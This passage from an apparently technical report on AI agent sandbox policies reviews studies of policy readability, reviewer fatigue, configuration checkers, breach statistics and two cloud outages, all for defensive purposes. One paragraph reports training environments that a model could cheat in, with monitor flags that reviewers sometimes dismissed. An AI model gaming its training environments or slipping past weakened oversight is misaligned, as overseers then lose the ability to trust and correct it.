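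Everyday English misled people too. "Red until Green" requires Green to come on eventually, but half of the 57 students, and nine of the eleven who thought aloud, gave at least one translation that missed this. One version of the language used the word `after` to mean "in the next state". Students misunderstood it, and Greenman and colleagues found signs of improvement when they renamed it `next_state`. A YAML policy also uses English words, so an author who writes `access: read-only` will naturally expect the proxy to block a write.

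Most containment configurations use no temporal logic, and a list of permitted hosts is easier to read than a nested formula. The study is more relevant to the specification used to check the configuration. An engineer asked to express "the agent must not send anything after it reads customer data" in a formal language has the harder of the two jobs, and a checker will apply the resulting formula even if it is wrong.

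### An experiment on agent policies

None of these studies compares a declarative file with rules embedded in a program, compares YAML, Rego and Cedar with one another, or uses an agent's sandbox. The grid experiments compared ways of displaying and combining rules that were all declarative, so they cannot show whether an auditor would find more mistakes in the example agent's YAML than in the three Python functions.

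To test that, researchers could write the same requirements as an OpenShell policy, as Python checks, in Rego and in Cedar. Each participant would receive one version and a list of actions, such as "uv posts a file to the mirror", and predict which ones the sandbox allows. The researchers would then carry out the actions in a running sandbox and score the predictions against what happened. Scoring against the text would mark some wrong predictions as correct. For example, someone who reads `access: read-only` could reasonably predict that the proxy will block the post, but the file will still reach the mirror.

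The choice of faults could decide the result in advance. A host that should not be on the list allows a fair comparison because it can appear in any version. The redirect problem in `fetch` has no counterpart in the YAML, and the missing `enforcement` line has none in the Python. Researchers should score these format-specific faults separately and estimate how often each occurs in practice. They should also include some versions without faults, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise appear to catch every fault.

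How much help readers get will also matter. Some YAML readers should get only the file, while others should get either the effective policy with NVIDIA's documentation or a display of the resulting permissions like the grid. Readers of the Python need comparable help, such as a list of every place the program opens a file or a connection. Otherwise, an advantage for YAML might come from the display alone, as some of the grid's advantage did.

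Participants should be people who would do this work, including engineers and compliance staff. Groups of 18 were enough for the grid experiments because the differences were so large. If true accuracy on a question were 70% with one form and 85% with another, researchers would need about 120 people per group for a good chance of detecting the difference from that question alone.

### Approvals, dismissed warnings and changes to a file

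Experiments usually last about an hour, and participants know that somebody is watching, whereas people who supervise agents at work make similar decisions all day. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would have approved the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless. The decline in users' attention, which Anthropic noticed within weeks of the product's launch, is stronger evidence.

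The sandbox that Anthropic added cut approval requests by 84%. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. Anthropic doubts that this will remain effective as agents write more complicated commands and work in teams, since users have to notice that something is wrong before they can interrupt.

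Specialists can also dismiss warnings that are correct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems with its training environments, which are sets of tasks that a model practices on, with software that grades the results. Automated monitors flagged misconfigured environments and ones a model could cheat in, and a person then judged each flag. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. When Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month from April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

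Anthropic doesn't say how many flags the reviewers dismissed or why. The reviewers may have been tired or rushed, or the monitors may have raised so many false alarms that dismissing flags had become a reasonable habit. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to make the monitors more precise, so it appears to think both the reviewers and the monitors need to improve.

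A single policy file should reduce this kind of fatigue at first. One decision about a host covers every later connection to it, and the reviewer can make that decision without an agent waiting for an answer. But reviewers also have to approve changes to the file. If a company runs forty agents and each needs one new host a week, that is about eight changes every working day. Nearly all of them will be legitimate, as nearly all permission requests probably are, so a reviewer may well start approving them out of habit. A mistake would also last longer, because a permission in the file applies to every future session until someone removes it.

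Approvals during a session fall somewhere between the two. An OpenShell operator who approves a blocked request sees something like Claude Code's old permission requests, but the approval also covers every later connection of the same kind while the sandbox lasts.

Reviewers usually look at the lines that someone has added or removed. This brings back wesley's problem, because a new line can interact with others that are not on the screen. Some changes never appear in the file. A developer can attach a provider without editing the policy, and NVIDIA changed the effect of `best_effort` between June and November 2026 while users' files stayed the same. A company that reviews only edits to its own files would miss both kinds of change.

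A company can reduce the number of decisions reviewers make by automatically approving changes that only remove permissions. For other changes, it can show reviewers a list of what the agent would newly be able to do, as Multiview did for administrators. Multiview's results are encouraging, but its participants solved five problems, so the results may not hold for someone reviewing their eighth routine change of the day. Anthropic automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. This can catch errors a tired person would miss, but if people can overrule the tool, they can dismiss its warnings, as they did with the training environments. A company could measure its reviewers' attention by occasionally submitting changes that grant too many permissions and counting how many they approve.

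## Studies of infrastructure code and the tools that check it

Many companies already use programs to review changes to configuration files. Most of the evidence about these programs comes from infrastructure as code, which consists of files that other software reads to create servers, networks and permissions. A static checker examines such files without running the system they describe. It applies its rules the same way to every change, no matter how many it has already checked, but a person still has to decide what to do about each warning. How much a checker helps therefore depends on how many of its warnings are right and how many faults it misses.

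### From a file to a warning

A checker first parses the file into a tree of names and values. It then fills in variables and loads any modules, which are groups of settings that several files can share. Some checkers also build a graph of the resources in the files, because a setting in one block can change the effect of another. For example, a storage folder may look open to the public in its own block while a separate block closes it. Finally, the checker tests each resource against its rules and reports the resources that fail, usually with a file name and line number.

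Checkov, tfsec, Terrascan and Semgrep come with ready-made rules. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) explains that teams can run these tools in their delivery pipelines, the automated steps that test and release software. Teams can also write their own rules, which is called policy as code.

One tool for this is OPA, the policy engine that OpenShell's proxy consults, which can evaluate a file as well as a live request. A team could use a short rule in Rego, OPA's language, to catch the missing `enforcement` line in the example agent's policy:

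```rego
package sandbox

deny contains message if {
    some name, block in input.network_policies
    some endpoint in block.endpoints
    object.get(endpoint, "enforcement", "audit") != "enforce"
    message := sprintf("%s: %s is not enforced", [name, endpoint.host])
}
```

OPA parses the YAML and passes it to the rule as `input`. The first line inside the braces goes through the network blocks, and the second goes through the endpoints in each block. The third reads the endpoint's `enforcement` setting, or uses OpenShell's default, `audit`, if the setting is missing. If the value isn't `enforce`, OPA adds a message to the `deny` set. The `model_api` block passes, but the `package_mirror` block produces the message "package_mirror: mirror.example.org is not enforced", and the pipeline can then refuse the change.

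This rule still accepts an endpoint that has an `enforcement` line but no `protocol` line, although the proxy applies no request rules to that endpoint. It also misses hosts that an attached provider adds, unless the team runs it on the effective policy instead of the author's file. People will only think to write the rule after they learn that the default is `audit`.

### Rejecting a sandbox before it starts

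A developer can bypass a pipeline by changing a setting directly on the running system. Kubernetes therefore offers a later check, called admission control, which tests each request to create or change something in a cluster before accepting it. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents in isolation, provides an example. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* rejects any sandbox that lacks certain protections. Suppose a team submits this manifest, as Kubernetes users call a configuration file:

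```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: example-agent
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: agent
        image: registry.example.org/agent:1.4
```

One rule in the policy requires the gVisor isolation layer. In simplified form, it might look like this:

```yaml
validations:
- expression: >
    has(object.spec.podTemplate.spec.runtimeClassName) &&
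    object.spec.podTemplate.spec.runtimeClassName == 'gvisor'
  message: "Sandboxes must use gVisor"
```

The manifest has no `runtimeClassName`, so the expression is false. Kubernetes refuses to create the sandbox and returns the message.

Other rules forbid the sandbox from sharing the host's network, mounting the host's folders, running as root or receiving a credential for the Kubernetes API. The policy checks all three places where a manifest can list containers, because an attacker could otherwise put a privileged container among those that run during setup, where a reviewer might not look. Agent Sandbox tests the policy by submitting one compliant sandbox and seventeen faulty ones to a real Kubernetes API server.

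The admission policy has no rules about where a sandbox may send data. Kubernetes keeps those limits in separate objects, so a sandbox can pass every check and still reach any address on the internet unless a network policy blocks it. The admission policy also has no effect until an administrator applies a second file that binds it to the cluster.

### Early counts and their accuracy

Researchers have mostly measured infrastructure code by counting security smells, which are patterns that suggest a weakness, such as a password written into a file. Rahman, Parnin and Williams (2019) read 1,726 scripts for *The Seven Sins* and identified seven smells. They built a checker called SLIC for Puppet, a language for configuring servers, and ran it on 15,232 scripts from 293 open-source repositories. SLIC reported 21,201 smells, including 1,326 hard-coded passwords. The smells remained in the code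 for a median of 20 months.

*Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019) repeated the study for two other configuration tools and reported 46,600 smells in 50,323 scripts from 813 repositories. Rahman and others later examined 2,039 Kubernetes manifests from 92 repositories. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) reports that they found 1,051 misconfigurations. *The Kubernetes Security Landscape* (2024) lists the largest groups as insecure HTTP (58%), hard-coded secrets (16%) and missing security contexts, the settings that limit a container's privileges (10%).

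These totals are several years old, and they are only as accurate as the checkers that produced them. A checker's precision is the share of its warnings that are correct, and its recall is the share of real faults that it finds. Rahman and colleagues measured a precision of 99% for SLIC. *Leveraging Practitioners' Feedback to Improve a Security Linter* (Reis, Abreu and colleagues, 2022) tested SLIC again on other projects. Two of the researchers judged 502 warnings and put its precision at 64% in one sample and 55% in another. The projects' own maintainers judged 298 warnings and accepted only 83 (28%).

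The maintainers had information that SLIC lacked. For instance, SLIC flagged usernames as secrets, although some of them appear in public documentation. It also flagged every web address beginning with `http://`, including those of trusted package sources. Maintainers accepted one of the 73 warnings about HTTP. Insecure HTTP makes up more than half of the Kubernetes total, so that total is a poor guide to how many applications were exposed, although insecure HTTP may matter more between services in a Kubernetes cluster than it does for package downloads.

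The 28% figure has its own weakness, since the researchers opened 228 issues and got clear answers to only 33. However, *IntelliSA* (Mei and Fu, 2026) found the same precision for SLIC by a different method, using Puppet scripts that human raters had labelled line by line without a checker.

Reis and colleagues also showed that better rules can remove many false alarms. They revised SLIC's rules after talking to maintainers and Puppet's developers, then made further changes in a study with 131 practitioners. The new checker lets a team list addresses where HTTP is acceptable and switch off warnings about usernames. Its precision reached 83%. The study focused on precision, so it is less clear how many real weaknesses the narrower rules miss.

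*GLITCH* (2022) introduced a checker that translates Puppet, Ansible and Chef scripts into one common form, so its developers can write each rule once. It had higher precision and recall than the earlier tools. *Polyglot Code Smell Detection for Infrastructure as Code with GLITCH* (Saavedra, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2023) extended it to Docker and Terraform. When Mei and Fu tested GLITCH, it found 94% of the labelled smells in Puppet scripts, but 58% of its warnings were false.

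One of those false warnings concerned this line:

```
$db_user = pick($ironic_hash['db_user'], 'ironic')
```

One line in a script takes a database username from a separate settings store and uses `ironic` if the store has none. GLITCH, a tool that checks infrastructure code, translates the line into a variable with a name and a value, then applies its rule for hard-coded secrets. It reports a secret because the name contains "user" and the fallback value is plain text. This is a false alarm, since the fallback is a harmless default and the actual username is known only when the script runs.

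### How far checkers disagree

Labels on scripts cover only the faults that raters noticed. For *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026) planted the faults themselves. They collected 79 recommendations, mostly from published security guidelines, and wrote 241 manifests that each broke one of them. They then ran ten scanners with default settings. A scanner got credit for a recommendation if it caught any of the manifests that broke it. The table shows six of the ten scanners.

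| Scanner | Built-in rules | All faults (of 79) | Access control (of 26) | Network (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 43 | 12 | 0 |
| Trivy | 169 | 42 | 10 | 0 |
| Polaris | 44 | 41 | 7 | 2 |
| Kubescape | 262 | 34 | 3 | 1 |
| Checkov | 113 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Kubesec | 22 | 19 | 2 | 0 |

Even the best scanner missed almost half of the faults. The scanners did badly on both access control and network rules, the parts closest to an agent's containment configuration, although there were only five network faults, too few for a precise comparison. The number of rules was a poor guide to a scanner's quality, because Polaris had a sixth as many rules as Kubescape but found more faults.

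The scanners also rated the severity of faults differently. On a common ten-point scale, their ratings for a container with a writable main filesystem ranged from 0.1 to 9.5. A team that blocks only "critical" problems would therefore block such a container with one scanner and allow it with another.

Scanners disagree about cloud templates too. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran Checkov, KICS and Trivy on 1,196 templates written by language models. Checkov and KICS each reported about 14,000 findings, and Trivy reported 10,753. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) found a much wider gap in pass rates. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the most detailed prompts, 79.2% of its valid files passed Trivy and 1.9% passed Checkov, partly because a file could pass Trivy with low-severity problems but had to satisfy every Checkov rule. An auditor who hears that a configuration "passed"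 needs to know which tool the team used and what counted as a failure.

Experts also disagree, so more consistent tools would not settle every case. Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners whether various deployment tasks involved a meaningful security decision, and they agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance.

Zhang, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes*, collected 719 defects that developers had reported and repaired, then ran eight static tools on the affected files. The highest average precision was 28%, and no tool's average recall exceeded about 1%. These figures understate the tools' performance, because the researchers counted a warning as false if it concerned anything outside their list, even a real weakness that nobody had reported. The list also favours faults that stop something from working, and only nine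 of the 719 defects exposed data to people who should not have had it. The planted faults are probably a better guide for an agent's sandbox, because people rarely report excessive permissions.

### What developers do with the warnings

Developers who answer a warning often agree with it. Rahman and colleagues reported 1,000 randomly chosen smells in Puppet code and received 212 answers, 148 of which agreed that the fault needed fixing. For Ansible and Chef, developers agreed with 65 of the 94 reports they answered. Both acceptance rates are about 70%, far above the 28% that Reis and colleagues found. The difference may come partly from who chose to reply, since nearly four-fifths of the Puppet reports got no answer.

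More selective reports to developers have led to some fixes. Zhang and colleagues wrote a checker for two kinds of defect that existing tools did not cover, and reported 44 cases with proposed repairs. Developers confirmed 26 and had fixed 19 of them by the time of the study. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) found 634 network misconfigurations in 287 Kubernetes applications, and its proposed remedies led to fixes in more than thirty applications.

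Without such reports, many faults remain. Ghorab and colleagues compared early and stable releases of 73 Kubernetes packages. Of 336 misconfigurations in the early releases, developers had corrected 72 by the stable release, and 21 new ones had appeared. They corrected 55% of the problems with resource limits and health checks but only 16% of those with access and privileges. The developers may never have run the scanners that found these problems, so the low figure doesn't mean they knew about them and chose not to fix them. The low figure does fit the pattern in access repairs, where excess permissions tend to remain.

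### Language models as checkers and repairers

A language model can use context that a fixed rule ignores, such as a comment explaining why a port is open, but early results were weak. Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash complete scripts from GitHub. When asked for a general security review, GPT-4o found 42% of the security smells and Gemini found 51%. Step-by-step instructions raised both figures above 65%.

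Mei and Fu compared several approaches on the same labelled scripts. They asked newer models to check the scripts using GLITCH's rules. They also built IntelliSA, which runs GLITCH and then uses a small model to discard warnings that look false. They trained the small model on examples produced by a larger one, Claude Sonnet 4. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Checker | Puppet | Ansible | Chef |
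|---|---|---|---|
| GLITCH | 42%, 94% | 74%, 98% | 60%, 73% |
| GPT-5 with GLITCH's rules | 54%, 69% | 68%, 91% | 55%, 60% |
| Grok 4 Fast with GLITCH's rules | 72%, 78% | 83%, 91% | 67%, 63% |
| IntelliSA | 85%, 85% | 95%, 82% | 88%, 68% |

Used alone, the models missed more smells than GLITCH did. As a filter, a model removed most of the false alarms, but it also discarded some correct warnings, about one in six for Ansible. A company that adds such a filter should keep the discarded warnings and check a sample of them, because the filter can dismiss correct warnings, as Anthropic's reviewers did. These models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the recall figures probably understate what a current model would find.

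Models can also attempt the repair. Ghorab and colleagues tested six models on 13,495 misconfigurations in Kubernetes files. Given only the faulty file, GPT-5.4 repaired 44% of the misconfigurations, and 30% of its answers were not valid files. It repaired 90% when the prompt named the type of fault and 91% when the prompt also described it. Adding a program that corrects the file's structure to match the official Kubernetes format raised the repair rate to 99%. The repairs also introduced new misconfigurations, including 79 in the final version of the test.

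In this study, a file counted as "repaired" if it was valid and three scanners raised no alerts. Two of those scanners, Snyk and kube-score, had each found fewer than 30% of the faults that Krieger and colleagues planted. Nobody deployed the repaired files to see whether the applications still worked. A model could therefore score well by deleting a feature that triggered an alert, or by rewriting a dangerous setting in a form that the scanners don't detect.

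Shaw also used scanner alerts to compare files written by language models with files written by people. The models' files had between 3.2 and 3.9 times as many alerts per resource as human-written files of similar size. About half of the prompts asked for something insecure, such as an open port, but the models' files still had a higher rate when Shaw left those prompts out. The gap was widest for files with a single resource, which reviewers are likely to read least carefully. The human-written files came from three public repositories of reference and production-style templates, and may be tidier than what most teams write. Even so, a team that asks a model to draft an agent's policy has good reason to check the draft with something other than the same model.

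### What the files do not contain

Some faults depend on facts that do not exist until deployment. Zhang and colleagues identified 15 kinds of defect and concluded that detecting five of them, including missing dependencies and faulty conditions in templates, requires information from a running cluster. A correct file can also become wrong when the software that reads it changes. Reddit was down for five hours in March 2023 because a configuration file selected machines by a label that newer versions of Kubernetes had abandoned. To catch this, a checker needs to know which version the cluster runs. OpenShell's `best_effort` setting causes a similar problem.

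Interactions between files are easier to check if somebody has written a rule for them. GLITCH examines each element of a script separately, so it can't detect that a permission refers to an account that no file creates. Zhang and colleagues' checker looks for such broken references, and for template values that are fixed but should be adjustable. In a sample of its warnings, precision was 83% and recall 92%. But the checker needs all the relevant files. If the sandbox manifests and network policies are in different teams' repositories, a tool that runs on only one repository will miss a sandbox with no network policy.

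It is harder to check whether a setting suits its purpose. SLIC warns about any service that listens on `0.0.0.0`, which means it accepts connections from every network. Reis and colleagues point out that a mail server has to do this and a database server should not. The setting looks the same in both cases, so the checker needs information about what the server is for. A company can supply some of this information in advance, for example by listing the hosts that its coding agents may contact. The checker can then report any host outside the list, but it can't determine whether a particular agent needs all the hosts on it.

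### From cloud templates to agent files

Checkers for agent configurations already exist. Many examine settings for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools through programs called MCP servers. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a checker that reads nine formats of MCP configuration and checks them for overly broad file access and missing sandboxing.

The best evidence on such files comes from Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, who ran a checker on 3,171 public repositories of configuration for coding agents. Of these, 2,660 were assembled setups, and the rest were collections of skills, which are reusable instructions for agents. The checker found at least one of three security exposures in 409 setups, or 15.4%:

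| Exposure | Setups affected |
|---|---|
| An MCP server package with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) |
| A skill that approves a broad class of commands in advance | 101 (3.8%) |
| Settings that grant broad permission to run programs | 67 (2.5%) |

If an entry doesn't fix a package's version, the agent can later run different code even though the file hasn't changed, so a reviewer who approves the entry is also approving future versions of the package. One of the broad permissions was `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program. A rule can detect both patterns in a single file without any information about the project, much as existing rules detect an open port in a cloud template.

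The study also shows how a checker can apply the wrong rules to a new format. Its checker originally treated permission to run any `find` command as permission to run any program, because the `-exec` option of `find` can launch other programs. Claude Code's documentation excludes that option from such permissions. The researchers had written a second program to verify the findings, and it agreed with the checker in 8,435 of 8,547 cases, but both programs contained this error. The researchers withdrew 62 findings after reading the documentation.

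Kapner and colleagues did not measure how many exposures the checker missed or what the agents could do in practice. Their search favoured repositories that advertise agent tools, so the 15.4% figure may not hold for private companies. One author reviewed the classifications by hand and agreed with 93% of them overall, but with only 71% of those that had required a language model to judge context.

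The older counts of Puppet or Kubernetes smells are a poor guide to how often agent policies are wrong, because the formats and the typical mistakes differ. The pattern of checker errors should carry over, though. Checkers are good at recognising a known bad setting, but they produce many false alarms until people who use the format help refine the rules. Agent formats have had less time for that refinement, and their meaning can change within months. They are easier to check in one respect, because an OpenShell policy has no variables or loops to resolve.

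None of these studies tested a checker on OpenShell or Docker sandbox policies. Researchers could do so with planted faults, as Krieger and colleagues did for Kubernetes. The faults could include a missing `enforcement` line, a writable system folder, an attached provider that adds hosts, and an allowed host that looks plausible but that the agent does not need. General-purpose rules could catch the first two. Catching the third requires checking the effective policy, and catching the fourth requires a separate statement of which hosts the agent should reach.

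## How often misconfiguration causes breaches and outages

Many of the faults that checkers find in repositories never harm anyone. To find out how often misconfiguration does real damage, investigators have to trace breaches and outages back to their causes. Few such cases involve AI agents so far, but companies have investigated failures of ordinary computer systems for decades. Their estimates of the share caused by misconfiguration range from almost none to nearly all, mainly because the companies count different things.

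### What the breach reports count

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 22,624 breaches from the year to October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors supplied the data, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. An event counts as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorized. Employees' errors caused 1,750 of the breaches, or about 8%.

Besides misconfiguration, that group of errors includes sending data to the wrong person (misdelivery), losing it and publishing it by accident. Verizon names misdelivery first and misconfiguration second among the most common errors. If the order reflects frequency, and few breaches involved both, misconfiguration caused at most half of the breaches in the group, or about 4% of all breaches.

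Verizon also defines misconfiguration narrowly, as someone putting a data store on the internet without suitable access controls. If an attacker steals an employee's password, finds that the account has far more permissions than the job needs, and copies the customer database, the breach would probably count as an intrusion, even though tighter permissions might have prevented it.

Excess permissions of this kind seem to be common. Verizon examined maps of who can access what inside a set of organizations. In 16% of the organizations, an attacker with an ordinary account had roughly an 80% chance or better of taking over an important administrative account or system. The same analysis looked at the techniques for gaining privileges or stealing credentials in a public catalog of attack techniques. Restricting permissions helps against about 65% of these techniques, changing other settings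 against 33%, and installing patches against about 10%. These percentages do not account for how often attackers use each technique.

Figures from two European sources measure other things. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* covers data from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. CERT-EU, the team that handles attacks on the EU's own institutions, published the *Threat Landscape Report 2025*.

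| Source | Cases counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, all breaches | 22,624 breaches | Errors of every kind: 8% |
| Verizon, how attackers got in | 19,905 breaches, leaving out errors and insider misuse | Software vulnerabilities 31%, credential abuse 13% |
| ENISA, in Infosecurity Magazine | Intrusions, from a study of 4,875 incidents | Phishing 60%, vulnerabilities 21%, botnets 10%, malicious applications 8% |
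| CERT-EU | Nine significant incidents | Vulnerabilities in seven |

ENISA's four categories add up to 99%, which leaves 1% for every other way in. But they describe how attackers broke in, so they don't cover databases that their owners left open. The 31% figure has the same limitation because it comes from a set of breaches that excludes errors. Neither source can show that misconfiguration is rarer than phishing or unpatched software. CERT-EU's nine incidents are too few to support any percentage.

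Almost every computer is misconfigured if the definition is broad enough. Verizon also reports the results of automated checks of desktops and servers against security guidelines. About 97% of the devices failed the check on locking an account after repeated failed logins, and 90% failed a check for passwords of at least 15 characters. Most of those devices have presumably never been part of a breach.

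Errors made up 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, but this doesn't mean that people have become better at configuring systems. Over the same editions, the share that Verizon classes as "system intrusion" rose from 36% to 61%, though Verizon warns that its data may overrepresent ransomware because so many samples are available. Verizon also says that errors caused breaches slightly more often than the year before. If that refers to the number of breaches, then breaches caused by errors increased, but their share fell because the total grew faster.

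According to an appendix to the report, these shares should not be read as an organization's own risk. The data include an attack only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, and a contributor has a record of it. Misconfigurations may be especially easy to miss. Security researchers find most of the exposed data stores and try to tell the owners, but Verizon cannot know how often somebody else copied the data first.

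### The forecast that customers would be at fault

The highest figure comes from Gartner, a research and advisory company, which forecast that 95% of cloud security failures through 2020 would be the customer's fault. Solutions Review's *95 Percent of Future Cloud Security Failures Will Be the Customer's Fault* traces the forecast to a set of Gartner predictions for 2016 and later years, and credits the argument to the analyst Jay Heiser. Gartner later extended the period and raised the percentage. *Cloud Security and the Shared Responsibility Model* (2020), from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, quotes "at least 95%" through 2022. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud Security Posture Management Insight* gives at least 99% through 2023, and IBM's *Cloud security evolution* gives 99% through 2025.

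The forecast rests on judgment. According to an extract in Civil Service World's *Clouds Are Secure*, Gartner reasoned that the big public cloud services had proved highly resistant to attack. Heiser wanted companies to stop avoiding those services out of fear, and in Gartner's *Is the Cloud Secure?* he warns technology chiefs against "unsubstantiated cloud security worries". The providers' good record is a reason to expect most failures to begin with customers, but it isn't enough to establish whether the share is 80% or 99%. In Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021), a former industry analyst mostly agreed with the 99% version from experience, adding that "it feels right".

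The breach data neither confirm nor refute the forecast, because none of these reports classifies cloud failures by who was at fault. Fault also depends on how a provider and its customer divide the work, which CIS calls the shared responsibility model. If customers are responsible for their own accounts, software and settings, then a phished password, an unpatched server and an open database are all the customer's fault, so the forecast could be right even if misconfiguration caused very few of the failures. Gartner, as quoted by Palo Alto Networks, blames "customer misconfiguration, mismanagement and mistakes" together, so the 99% is not a figure for misconfiguration alone.

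The Security Boulevard contributor also thought that the forecast, if true, was a sign that something needed fixing, since cloud providers have more money and expertise than their customers. The example agent's policy also raises the question of whether providers should do more to guard against customers' mistakes. Its author mistakenly left out the `enforcement` line, but the omission would have been harmless if NVIDIA had set a stricter default.

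### Errors in working firewalls

Breach reports trace damage back to its cause, whereas an auditor examines a configuration in use that may not have done any harm. The closest evidence to an auditor's work comes from firewalls, whose rules determine which network traffic may pass, much as an agent's network policy does. Companies rarely let outsiders see these rules, but Wool (2009), in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, obtained 84 sets of them, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco PIX firewalls. They came from organizations that had used a commercial tool to analyze their rules between 2003 and 2005.

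Wool looked for 36 kinds of error, all of them violations of well-established guidelines. In 42% of the firewalls, the rules let in Microsoft network services from outside, a route that several internet worms had used. More than 80% let over 256 machines send email directly to the outside. That can be reasonable in a small company, but in a large one it means nobody is properly controlling outgoing mail. Wool did not know what each company wanted its firewall to do, so the study couldn't detect rules that followed the guidelines but contradicted the company's own policy.

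An earlier study by the same author, with 37 Check Point rule-sets from 2001, had found more errors in more complex rule-sets. To test this across two brands, Wool needed a measure of complexity that suited both:

```
Check Point:  complexity = rules × interfaces + objects
Cisco PIX:    complexity = lines in the file − 50
```

Interfaces are the firewall's connections to different networks, and objects are the named machines and groups that the rules refer to. A Check Point firewall applies one set of rules to every interface, while a PIX file has a separate list for each. Multiplying the number of Check Point rules by the number of interfaces makes the two firewalls' scores roughly comparable. The 50 lines allow for standard text that appears in every PIX file. A Check Point firewall with 100 rules, 4 interfaces and 500 objects would score 900, and doubling the interfaces would raise the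 score to 1,300.

More complex configurations again had more errors, for both brands. PIX firewalls had somewhat fewer errors than Check Point firewalls of similar complexity, but the largest PIX configurations had about as many as the worst Check Point ones. The earlier study found slightly fewer errors with newer software, but this one did not. According to Wool, this is because all 36 errors concern basic filtering, which had hardly changed between versions.

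The sample may contain more bad configurations than usual because the firewalls all belonged to owners who were willing to pay for auditing software. Some were willing to pay because they felt they could no longer manage their rules without it.

The link with complexity could also arise simply because complex firewalls tend to have more rules. Wool counted each kind of error once per firewall, however many rules contained it. If every rule had a 0.5% chance of containing a particular error, a firewall with 79 rules, the median for Check Point, would have about a 33% chance of containing that error somewhere, and one with 617 rules, the largest in the study, would have about a 95% chance. The correlation therefore does not prove that people make more mistakes per rule when a configuration is complicated. A firewall with more rules would still be riskier for the company, though, since an attacker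 may need only one bad rule.

An agent's policy starts out much smaller than a firewall's. The example has 23 lines, while the PIX files in the study had between 71 and 3,259. The effective policy is larger than the example, and it will keep growing if people add hosts without removing old ones. The firewall result is a reason to give each agent its own short policy instead of one long policy for all of them.

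Wool notes that a well-configured firewall could easily have blocked worms such as Blaster. Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows, so a breach report that records only one cause per event would list it under software vulnerabilities and omit the firewall rules that let it in.

### Two outages that began with data

A configuration mistake usually makes a system too strict or too permissive. It can also crash the software that reads the configuration, as happened at Google Cloud on June 12, 2025. Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report in full on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

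Google checks requests to its cloud services with a program called Service Control, which reads policy data and determines whether each request is authorized and within its quota. On May 29 Google added code for a new kind of quota check and released it one region at a time, so that any problem would show up in one place first. No problem appeared during the release, because the new code would run only when a policy used the new check, and no policy used it yet.

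On June 12 somebody added a policy with some fields left blank by mistake, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code used a blank field without checking that it contained anything. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within forty. In one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to two hours and forty minutes.

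Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for a large number of websites, describes a similar failure on November 18 of that year. One of its systems estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program. It relies on a file listing the traits that a machine learning model should consider, and a database query rebuilds that file every five minutes. In shortened form, with a comment added, the query was:

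```sql
SELECT name, type FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'
-- no condition on which database to search
```

The missing condition had previously made no difference, because the account that ran the query could see the table's description in only one database. That morning, as part of a project to make access control more precise, engineers gave users explicit permission to see a second database that held the same tables, so the query began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that read it had reserved memory for 200. The duplicates pushed the file past that limit, and the software crashed because it had no code to handle the error.

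Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so the query produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others. Cloudflare's network failed, recovered and failed again, and its staff at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

Someone reviewing Cloudflare's change that morning would have seen a sensible improvement to database permissions. A query that had not changed generated the faulty file automatically. The reviewer could have foreseen the failure only by knowing that a program elsewhere depended on the old permissions. Automatic checks on the data would have been more useful. A rule that certain fields may not be blank could have stopped Google's policy, and a limit on the number of rows could have stopped Cloudflare's file before it reached the network. Cloudflare has since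 promised to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks data from its users.

Both companies had slower release procedures for code than for data. Google released its new code region by region but sent the policy everywhere at once, and it now plans to distribute such data in stages. Rules embedded in a program would have gone through the slower release automatically. A company that moves its agents' rules from code to a policy file could unintentionally lose that protection, especially if changes to the file reach running sandboxes within minutes.

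Designers of an agent's sandbox also have to decide what happens when the policy software fails. Google intends to redesign Service Control so that a failed check lets requests through. That makes sense for a quota, where a mistake wastes some computing capacity, but in a sandbox it would remove the agent's restrictions. Cloudflare's login service for private applications blocked everyone who failed to authenticate during its outage, which is the safer way to fail. OpenShell's default for bad policies is similarly strict.

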